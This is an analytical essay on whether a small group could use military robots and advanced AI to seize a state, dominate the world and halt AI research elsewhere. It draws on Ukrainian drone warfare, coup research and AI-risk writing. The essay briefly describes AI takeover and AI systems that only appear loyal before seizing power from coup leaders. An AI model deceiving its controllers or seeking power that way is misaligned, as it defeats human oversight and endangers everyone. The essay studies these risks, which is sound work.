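# Military robots, seizure of power by a small group, and the forced halting of AI research elsewhere

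## The scenario and where it comes from

For more than twenty years, writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the possibility that one group could gain so large a technological lead that it could rule the world and keep anyone else from catching up. More recent work describes how such a group might come to power, with armed drones and robots replacing soldiers and a handful of people commanding them. Together, these ideas form a scenario in which a few people use machines to take over a powerful state, outmatch other states, halt AI research elsewhere and rule for a very long time. No army has replaced its soldiers with robots, and the later steps exist only as forecasts and arguments.

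The takeover at the start of the scenario is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power and relies on AI where earlier plotters needed people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, expect the main danger to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. According to the report, such a person most plausibly seeks a much more moderate amount of power at first and goes on from there. The motive could be vanity, ideology or a sincere belief that a catastrophe will follow if nobody takes charge. The report makes no claim about how common such people are.

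### Four links

The scenario is easier to judge as a chain of four links, because each can hold while the next one fails.

1. Machines do the fighting that soldiers used to do. A country can get this far without anyone gaining personal control, for instance if it buys its robots from several manufacturers and gives no single commander enough of them to stage a coup.
2. A few people come to control that force, and through it the state. Their power may still end at the border. The ruler of a mid-sized country whose robots obey only him might be safe from his own generals and still face neighbours with nuclear weapons and better AI.
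3. The group's state becomes stronger than all the others, because of its robot army or because of the lead in AI behind it. Superiority doesn't by itself stop anyone's research. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union built one anyway.
4. The group stops AI development elsewhere and stays in power. Even here one half can fail without the other: the group might close every foreign laboratory, and then its leader dies and his deputies fight over the succession.

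The lead in AI could also come before the robot army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few people with sole access to very advanced AI could use it to develop autonomous weapons quickly.

A chain like this is less likely than any of its links. If each of the four links had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of them. The chance of each later link also has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and people's intuition tends to get this wrong. AI good enough to replace soldiers would probably also help with planning, weapons design and surveillance, which would make the later links more likely. If the first link had a 50% chance and each later one 80%, the whole chain would have a chance of about 26%.

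### Weapons, chips and decisive leads

Most armed drones have what military writers call a human "in the loop", a person who approves each attack, typically a pilot who sees the target on a screen. With a human "on the loop", the weapon picks targets and attacks them while a person watches and can veto. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part after someone has switched the weapon on. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition includes weapons with a human veto, since they fire if the supervisor does nothing.

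Others use a narrower definition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reserves the phrase "fully autonomous" for weapons that remove people from both choosing targets and attacking them. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, calls the weapons now in use in Ukraine partially autonomous.

These degrees matter for a coup because they determine how many people the force needs. If a human must approve every shot, a fleet of millions of drones needs a huge number of operators, and any of them can refuse. If humans only hold a veto, one supervisor can watch hundreds of machines, but has less time to object as the fighting gets faster. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects militaries to face pressure to reduce human control. He told the interviewer Luisa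 Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still control most drones remotely, but that competition for speed might force militaries to hand control to machines. He thought the shift would take decades.

The AI in such a force, or the AI that designs it, would probably come from a frontier AI project, a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These projects train their systems using software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so developers link large numbers of specialised chips into what Fortune (2026) describes as "interconnected computing resources grouped together to train or power AI". The chips and their processing power are usually called compute, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP),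 or single steps of arithmetic.

So far, AI has improved with more compute. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems improve predictably at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. A project can also use its training chips to run the finished system. Amodei expects clusters in about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If the model is good enough, the result would be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", though he admits that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

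Davidson and colleagues do a similar calculation for 2030. They start from an estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) by then. Each chip does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of capacity, so together they do nearly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the total by these estimates gives between one million and ten billion copies, assuming that AI by then gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and the brain estimates alone differ by a factor of ten thousand, so it gives little more than a sense of scale. It does show why chips matter at both the start and the end of the scenario. A very large cluster could replace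 a very large staff, which is how a few people could manage without one, and a hostile state can withhold or destroy chips because they are physical objects.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the remaining term, decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. This requires much more than having the strongest army. The United States spends more on its military than any other country, but it still couldn't take over Russia or China, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A group with a decisive strategic advantage would need some way to prevent or survive that retaliation.

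### How the idea developed

The second half of the chain is older than the first. Bostrom was discussing a "singleton hypothesis" on an internet mailing list while he worked at the London School of Economics, apparently in 1998. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

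That short paper already includes the forced halt. Bostrom wrote that a state, an elite group or even an individual might get a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies that affect its own security. He added that the arrangement might last forever if surveillance and "mind control" became good enough to prevent challenges from within.

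Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination. He worried that nothing would be left to correct a bad one. A badly run state today can fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration or suffer an invasion, and its citizens can look abroad for a better model. A world with one ruler has none of these checks. He also warned that creating a singleton by force, while other strong powers still existed, could be harmful and dangerous. He did not explain how a small group would get command of the leading state, and he did not mention robot soldiers.

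Later writers added detail to parts of this. In 2018 Alexey Turchin considered whether someone could achieve dominance with narrow AI, which excels at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. In a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that small groups could use AI to lock in their control and become very hard to displace.

Davidson and colleagues described most of the first half of the scenario in April 2025. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence. Such AI would have to surpass top human experts in fields like weapons development and strategic planning, and control robots that can fully replace soldiers. They focus mainly on the seizure of a single state, but say that a successful coup in the country at the frontier of AI, which they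 take to be the United States now and possibly China later, could let the coup's leaders control the rest of the world.

Footnote 8 supports this larger claim by listing several ways a country with superintelligence could gain dominance. It could prevent other countries from developing powerful AI, though the footnote doesn't explain how anyone would carry out this forced halt. It could also invent military technologies that upset the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, sustain faster economic growth than everyone else, or seize solar energy beyond the Earth once that becomes feasible. In footnote 9, Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if the coup leaders hold only one state, outsiders could keep them from making their rule permanent, although treaties of non-interference might protect them.

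The scenario reached the general press through Amodei. In March 2026 Business Today reported his warning that a very small group, or even a single leader, could in theory control an army of ten million autonomous drones. He had used the same figure on February 27 in an interview with CBS News. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US Department of War, which insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models. Amodei refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the interviewer asked what could go wrong with such weapons, he first mentioned errors such as shooting a civilian, then asked her to imagine "one person or a small set of people" coordinating a fleet of ten million drones. He said human soldiers belong to a chain of accountability that assumes common sense, and that somebody needs to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no".

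This is milder than the headlines. Ten million is a round number in a hypothetical, and Amodei did not estimate when anyone might own such a fleet. He also did not want to rule one out, telling CBS News that the United States might need one at some point because its adversaries will have it. According to The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, he said earlier in the interview that today's AI is "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, so his immediate objection was technical. But he was worried about concentrated power before the dispute with the Pentagon became public. Reporting on his January essay, The Decoder described his main concern about these weapons as too few "fingers on the button". He is also an interested party, because he supplies the military and heads a frontier AI project. Heads of such projects are one of the groups that Davidson and colleagues worry about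 most.

### AI takeover and agreed pauses

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a different event, in which an AI system seizes power for itself. Amodei's essay separates the two in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei asks first whether his imagined country of geniuses might be hostile and dominate the world militarily, and then whether a dictator or a rogue company that controlled it could gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole". thezvi replies that the second danger follows from the first, because if a system can take over, so can whoever controls it. That seems right about capability, but the two events differ in whose goals the system serves, and the people giving the orders may be wrong about that. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup that succeeds with the help of AI systems that only appear loyal and later take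 power from the coup leaders.

A halt that states agree on is also different from a forced one, because states that sign an agreement accept limits on themselves, keep their own forces and can withdraw. In a forced halt, one group stops everyone else and decides for itself whether to carry on. Real proposals can contain some of both. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing" the most advanced AI, with outside evaluators inside the companies, common standards among them and, if possible, an agreement between governments. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also raised the idea of a global pause by agreement, which he called "unlikely". He wants democracies to slow down together while keeping their lead over autocracies as large as possible. Whether this would be an agreed halt or an imposed one from Beijing's point of view would depend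 on how the democracies kept their lead.

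## How far military robots can already replace soldiers

The war in Ukraine best shows how much of a soldier's work machines can do. Unmanned systems cause about 80% of Russian casualties, according to *Robotit eivät vuoda verta* ("Robots don't bleed"), an April 2026 article on the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset. But soldiers usually operate these systems from a distance. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN article by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), describes how two Russians surrendered in the summer of 2025 to a group of Ukrainian ground robots and drones controlled by a pilot several miles behind the front. A group that used such machines in a coup would still need people behind the front.

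### One attack, step by step

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small quadcopters, known as first-person-view (FPV) drones, that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The radio link often fails near the target, so some drones now carry software that locks on to a target and flies the last stretch alone. The best figures on this come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and drone makers. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, automatic guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two drones were often enough where eight or nine had been needed. These figures are consistent,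 since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit (1 ÷ 0.12). But they are estimates from interviews, some of them with people who make the equipment.

A guidance module costs $50 to $100, so Ukraine's military could fit one to most of its drones. In 2024 it bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while Ukraine made roughly two million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. That target would have meant about a million drones.

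Ground robots need more help with navigation. The operator sees the terrain from a camera close to the ground, so a reconnaissance drone has to watch from above, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* explains. Progress can be very slow. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) describes a robot that fetched a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026 over a heavily mined route. The round trip of about 24 km took 12 hours, an average of 2 km an hour.

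Software is better at finding targets. The Ukrainian systems that CSIS studied could recognise tanks, artillery and infantry from an average of one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in good conditions. Other systems listen for drones or sort through intercepted Russian messages. The founder of Griselda, one such text-analysis platform, claims that it replaces 99% of the human work of transcribing and interpreting intercepted messages. If that's even roughly right, the number of intelligence staff could fall faster than the number of pilots.

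Sources disagree about whether machines already decide to attack. CSIS found in early 2025 that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could independently find, select and engage targets, and that people still made the engagement decisions. A year later, The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of a TIME article, reported that some Ukrainian quadcopters can attack soldiers without a human in the loop when communications fail. The article doesn't make clear whether these drones pick new targets themselves, which would make them autonomous weapons, or only complete attacks on targets the pilot had picked before the signal dropped. It also doesn't establish how often either happens. The notes to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* mention a newer report by Bondar, which claims that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous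 unmanned system in combat. Autonomous weapons have probably reached the battlefield, but it seems nobody has shown that they do much of the fighting.

Militaries have long used automation in narrower settings. US warships carry a gun called the Close-In Weapon System that shoots down incoming missiles with very little human involvement. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official quoted in the Washington Post article *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), thinks critics of autonomous weapons overlook such systems. However, an incoming missile is a much easier target to judge than a person.

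People still do most of the work of coordinating many machines. Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told reporters that ground robots give a battle captain a shared live picture, so the captain can direct units without waiting for approval from above. This removes some paperwork and layers of command, but a person still directs the units. The American company Scout AI claims to have automated more of this work. In a February 2026 test, it gave its software the last known location of an enemy vehicle, and seven AI agents (programs that plan and act by themselves) sent out ground and air vehicles, found the target and attacked it without further human input. Scout AI ran the test itself, against a single vehicle, while negotiating $225 million worth of Pentagon contracts.

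Ground robots have replaced the most labour in resupply. Trucks can't safely reach the forward positions, so soldiers used to carry ammunition, water and batteries the last few kilometres on foot while drones constantly watched them. Robots in the Third Assault Brigade carried 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. Bidochko puts the Ukrainian army's total at more than 100,000 front-line missions by August 20, 2026. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, reports over 25,000 in August alone.

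Most of these missions involve no shooting. In the Third Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations, and 2% are combat. Verkkouutiset reports more than 9,000 missions in March 2026 and describes them as logistics and evacuation. This fits the brigade's records much better than the account in Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, which gives the same figure but describes the missions as carried out by armed ground robots.

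People still have to load, charge and repair the robots, and replace many of them. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the enemy destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him back alive.

### Positions that robots have taken or held

Ukrainian units have attacked without infantry since at least December 2024. That month, they used unmanned ground vehicles armed with machine guns in an attack near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, according to the Institute for the Study of War, cited in Antena 3's Romanian report *Imagini în premieră*. Soldiers steered all of these robots by remote control, according to CSIS.

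The better-known case is the surrender in the summer of 2025, which President Zelensky presented in April 2026 as the first capture of a position by machines alone. Small robots that looked like garden wagons, each carrying 66 pounds (30 kg) of explosives, drove towards a Russian trench. A drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, one robot blew itself up, and two Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reports the brigade's claim that the position had withstood two earlier assaults by other units. The surrender was filmed, but CNN's reporters found it hard to confirm that it was a world first. The brigade said its forces then secured the position. Deccan Herald notes that soldiers normally have to move in after such an attack to hold the ground, or at least to change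 the batteries.

In late 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that a single ground robot with a machine gun had held off Russian troops for 45 days with no soldier beside it. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports this as the corps's claim and adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that ground drones can hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry.

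The largest reported attack by ground robots suggests that such attacks are hard to scale up. In late October 2026 the Third Army Corps reportedly sent 28 robots against Russian lines, 18 with pairs of grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. Russian sources say their drones stopped the attack. Axe, in *Роботи замість піхоти* ("Robots instead of infantry"), calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but Defence24 had found no Ukrainian confirmation as of November 6 and considers both the number of robots and the outcome unsettled. The footage comes from the Russian side, and Axe, who is enthusiastic about robots, concedes that it doesn't show whether any of them got close enough to fire at a position.

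Robots have done better as part of a mixed force. The corps says Operation Vivaldi, an offensive it ended in October 2026, recovered 277 square kilometres. During the operation, heavy drones dropped explosive ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines while Ukrainian jamming blinded Russian reconnaissance drones. Robots usually scout, attack and clear the route before infantry follows, according to London Loves Business' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*.

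Even the Ukrainian commanders who promote these machines plan to keep most of their soldiers. Mykola Zinkevych, who led the 2025 assault, told CNN that his goal was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. Ukraine has strong reasons to replace as many soldiers as it can, because it is short of tens of thousands of trained infantry. The army received about 15,000 ground robots between early 2025 and April 2026, and the defence ministry planned to deliver 25,000 in the first half of 2026.

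### Russia, the United States and China

Russia used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024 and has since developed other models, such as the Courier and the Impulse. *Без единого пехотинца* ("Without a single infantryman"), an article in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, reports no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of combat ground robots at once.

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In July 2026 President Trump told officials in a memorandum to account for the fast-changing abilities of AI, and the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons that summer. A Senate defence bill would have the department "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping commanders responsible for the use of force. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*,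 a white paper from a Harvard study group, reports that the US Navy is introducing uncrewed surface vessels and that the Air Force's Loyal Wingman concept would let one person direct several aircraft that share data and adapt to threats.

China made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, an official part of its military modernisation in 2020, with 2035 as the target year. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security bodies when asked, which gives the army access to a large civilian robotics industry. In 2024, state television showed a Chinese robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. An exercise is weak evidence of how such a machine would perform under enemy fire and signal jamming. Ukraine's combat experience is better evidence, although the reports come largely from the units that use the robots.

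### Foundation's armed humanoid

Nearly all the robots described so far are wheeled or tracked vehicles and small aircraft, but Foundation, a San Francisco company started in 2024, is building a humanoid called Phantom for military work. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine, argues that a human-shaped robot could use the guns, grenade launchers and vehicles that armies already own. It could also, in principle, climb stairs and search buildings, which would make it more useful than a quadcopter to someone trying to control a city.

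Foundation sent two of its Phantom humanoid robots to Ukraine in early 2026. The company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the trial showed their potential to pick up supplies. Thubron's *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* reports that the first model can carry only about 44 pounds (20 kg), isn't waterproof and lacks the battery life for wide deployment. TIME's reporters watched a Phantom hold a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle, but Phantoms also collapsed more than once during the visit. In May 2026 the company released a video of a Phantom loading a mortar, and Duncan notes that it moved "gingerly".

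Foundation's other claims about its robots are mostly promises. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports that Phantom 2 will be waterproof, carry about 80 kg and run on a three-kilowatt-hour battery. Assuming the robot draws one kilowatt on average, the battery would last three hours. Foundation eventually wants to build 30,000 robots a year, and Pathak expects each to cost less than $20,000 once the company has made half a million robots. The company's government research contracts, worth $24 million so far, show that the US military is interested, but not that the robot can fight.

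### Jamming, batteries, weather and cities

Jamming is probably the most important technical limit, because a remote-controlled weapon is useless without its signal. Sources disagree about how badly it affects ground robots. Kirichenko considers them harder to jam than aerial drones, while 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots") notes that hills and vegetation weaken their radio links. Radio jamming doesn't affect fibre-optic cables, but they snag on trees and break. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga*, a Vietnamese summary of Axe's work, reports that Ukrainian engineers are therefore trying to put several control systems on each vehicle. More autonomy would also solve the problem, since a robot that needs no instructions can work without a signal, so better jamming gives armies another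 reason to remove human control.

Power and upkeep limit how long robots can work unattended. Most Ukrainian ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery runs out or the enemy finds and destroys them. Humanoid robots are more delicate because they have about 20 motors, and a minor glitch in any of them can disable the robot.

Bad weather blinds aerial drones, and attackers try to exploit this. On October 27, 2025, Russian forces sent 29 armoured vehicles towards two villages near Dobropillia and relied on fog and rain to hide them. They lost 15 vehicles and failed to break through, according to Euromaidan Press' *Six-hour tank assault, 29 armored vehicles, zero breakthroughs* (2025), which drew on reports from the Ukrainian units involved. Mines and artillery did much to stop the attack alongside drones, so the battle doesn't show that drones could have stopped it alone.

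Robots are even further from being able to control a population. Near the front in Ukraine, anyone moving on the other side of the line is likely to be an enemy soldier, whereas almost everyone in a city is a civilian. Robots patrolling a city would need to search homes, arrest people without killing them and tell an armed fighter from somebody with a phone. The TIME article gives the example of a child who runs up with open scissors, which any human recognises as a minimal threat. When the two Russians surrendered in 2025, drones escorted them to the Ukrainian lines, but humans took them into custody.

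Robots could help a small group with terror and assassination long before they could do the work of a police force. If the group were prepared to kill civilians, it could tolerate more mistakes and use much cruder machines to empty the streets, at least for a while. It might also target a few opponents, and TIME reports that drones with computer vision can already fly through windows to kill particular people.

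### How many people ten million drones would need

The number of operators that Amodei's hypothetical army of ten million drones would need is a useful measure of how far the technology has to go. It equals ten million divided by the number of drones each person can control.

| Drones per operator | Operators for ten million drones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 |
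| 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 |

Remote-controlled attacks in Ukraine sit near the top of this table. Each attacking robot needs one person to steer it and often a second to fly the reconnaissance drone above it. Automatic terminal guidance saves drones by raising hit rates, and it may let a pilot turn to the next drone a little sooner, but somebody still has to fly most of the route. In Scout AI's test, one order directed seven agents. Even if one operator could direct seven drones in combat, ten million drones would need about 1.4 million operators.

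Companies that stage drone light shows already fly thousands of drones from one computer, so sending orders to many machines is fairly easy. But those drones follow preset routes through empty air, and nobody is trying to shoot them down. In a war, operators have to notice and respond when the situation changes. Software would have to take over that work before each operator could control many more machines.

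The table also assumes that every drone is in use at once. If only 1% were flying at any moment, one operator per drone would require 100,000 people on duty, or 300,000 in three eight-hour shifts. Ukraine launches up to 9,000 drones a day. At that rate ten million would last about three years, so a force of this size could be more like a stockpile of ammunition than a standing army.

The machines would also need support crews. Suppose that each active machine needed attention every two days, as the 45-day robot did, and that one technician could service 50 machines a day, a number invented for illustration. Each technician could then look after 100 machines, and a fleet of ten million would need 100,000 technicians. Drones stored in boxes would need far less attention, while ground robots under fire would need more. Even a commander who had replaced every pilot with software could still depend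 on a workforce the size of a large army.

A handful of people could seize power with military robots only if the weapons chose targets reliably enough that nobody had to check each one. Other software would have to turn a broad order, such as "hold the capital", into millions of smaller decisions and revise them as things went wrong. The robots would have to keep operating when jamming cut them off from instructions. Machines would also have to do the charging, loading, transport and repair, which people still do in Ukraine even for the robots that go to the front in place of soldiers. If people still had to do any one of these jobs, the group would need thousands of helpers.

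A coup might need far fewer than ten million drones, however. Ten thousand could not occupy a large country, but they could threaten a parliament, a presidential palace or a few barracks. They would need 1,000 operators if each person controlled ten drones, but only 100 if each controlled a hundred, and a plotter might find 100 loyal people. It is uncertain how soon one person could control a hundred drones in a real fight. Collin Otis, Scout AI's co-founder, expects people to stop flying drones within about five years, but he sells the software that would replace human pilots. Scharre expects the shift to take decades.

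## Why seizing power has required soldiers' cooperation

A hundred loyal drone operators would be a large force by the standards of some past coups. Davidson and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Erica De Bruin, report that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Ghana's army had numbered about 10,000 in the 1960s, so ten men could not have beaten it in battle and needed the other soldiers to join them or stay out of the way. Robots could clearly replace the ten soldiers, but it is much less clear that they could replace the cooperation of everyone else.

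*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt can count without any deaths, but it is successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes attacks by people outside the state and self-coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on their own power. The paper's figures would therefore omit a president who sent robots to close parliament, or the head of an AI company who seized the capital with a private drone fleet. This makes the record of past coups a better guide to what generals can do than to what presidents or executives can do.

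### How officers choose a side

In a typical military coup, a senior officer sends troops to a few important buildings, threatens the people most likely to resist and announces on the radio that the old government has fallen. The coup succeeds if enough other people then act as though the officer already controls the country.

In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this using what game theory calls a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so chooses based on what they expect the others to do. Singh built his theory on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he rejects the view that coups are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular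 side wins.

During a coup attempt, an officer usually can't tell which side is ahead, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes how dangerous it is to pick the wrong one. He also doesn't want to start a civil war or shoot at his colleagues. So he tends to join whichever side he expects to win, even if he prefers the other.

Some invented numbers show how expectations can outweigh preferences. Suppose an officer gains 5 points if he ends up on the winning side and loses 5 if he ends up on the losing side. He also dislikes the plotters, which subtracts 2 points if he joins them. Let *p* be the probability he gives the coup of succeeding.

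- If he joins, he expects 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) − 2, or 10*p* − 7.
- If he resists, he expects 5(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 5 − 10*p*.

Joining is better when 20*p* is greater than 12, or *p* is above 0.6, so the officer will join a coup he dislikes once he thinks it has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. His joining also gives the next officer a reason to raise his own estimate.

Plotters therefore put much of their effort into shaping what other officers believe. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson gives an example from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Some of the commanders do, and others have been noncommittal. Nobody objects,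 because each assumes that the rest have agreed, and their silence makes the claim look true. Plotters use a captured radio station to create the same belief in the rest of the army.

This also helps to explain why plotters of higher rank succeed more often, as Singh finds when he compares coups by top officers, coups from the middle ranks and mutinies by ordinary soldiers. A general, unlike a corporal, can call the other commanders to a meeting.

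The same logic protects unpopular governments. Soldiers who despise a president will still arrest a mutineer if each expects to be punished for letting him go.

### Why rulers depend on armed people

Singh's theory is about the hours in which a coup succeeds or fails, while *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, examines the longer relationship between a ruler and his armed forces. A dictator has to share power with allies who could overthrow him, and no court or higher authority can make either side keep its promises. He also has to control the population. If he uses the army for this, he gives its officers weapons, money and a sense of their own importance, all of which they can use against him.

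In December 1967, sixty paratroopers deposed General Christophe Soglo, the ruler of Dahomey (now Benin). Soglo had used army units against striking workers, which one of his officers, Major Kouandété, disliked. Baynham recounts in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* that Kouandété decided to use his units to depose Soglo instead of breaking the strikes.

Kouandété's refusal shows that soldiers' independent judgement can start a coup as well as guard against one. Baynham argues that professional officers often see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government of the day. Such an officer may refuse a president's illegal order, but he may also decide that an elected president is ruining the country and must be removed.

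An army of robots that obeyed only the head of state would contain no majors who could make either decision. Any ruler who feared his own officers would find this attractive. Such an army would make mutinies and coups from the middle ranks much harder, and a seizure of power from the top much easier.

### Coups since 1950

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and later became rarer, although 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded. The totals depend a good deal on definitions. Singh, for example, counts more attempts in a period ten years shorter.

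A success rate of about half makes coups look easier than they are. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to an open move, because such plots are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. A colonel who quietly approaches other commanders, gets no support and gives up doesn't appear in the figures. The success rate therefore applies only to people who thought their chances were good enough to try, and the 230 recorded failures don't include many of the cases in which soldiers' reluctance would have mattered most.

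Military coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues say this is because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In the calculation above, every officer would start with a *p* close to zero, and a radio announcement would barely change it. But these democracies are less secure against their own leaders. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power. Powell and Thyne's definition doesn't cover that kind of takeover.

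Elsewhere, very small forces have sometimes been enough to seize power. Baynham reports that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966, and that Mobutu took the Congolese capital with 200 men in 1960. Davidson and colleagues also cite the ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981 and 150 who they say overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon in 1963.

The Gabon example is wrong in two respects. Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* dates the coup to 18 February 1964 and lists it as a failure. While the senior officers of Gabon's small army stayed at home, the plotters arrested M'ba without firing a shot, but they had apparently not considered what France would do. French paratroopers overthrew the new government on the night of 19 February and put M'ba back in office. The case still shows that 150 people could capture a government whose own army stood aside, though French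 troops removed them after about two days.

### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters in Moscow nominally commanded far more force than any of these groups. They included the Soviet Union's vice-president, defence minister and interior minister, and the head of the KGB, the state security service.

On 18 August the plotters cut off the telephones at President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and sent a delegation to demand that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they kept him there under guard. The next morning, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill and an emergency committee had taken charge. Tanks drove into Moscow.

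The plotters had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside it and denounced the coup as illegal. Some tank crews sided with him, and tens of thousands of civilians gathered to protect the building. That evening the state television news showed him on the tank. Officers all over the country could now see that the committee was not in full control.

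On 20 August the plotters prepared to storm the building overnight with paratroopers and KGB commandos. Officers who studied the plan expected it to kill many civilians. Members of Alpha, the KGB's best-known commando unit, refused to take part, and senior commanders in the airborne forces and the air force held back or opposed the plan. The assault never took place, although three civilians died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and Gorbachev returned to the capital early the next day. Powell and Thyne count the coup as a failure because the plotters removed him for only three days.

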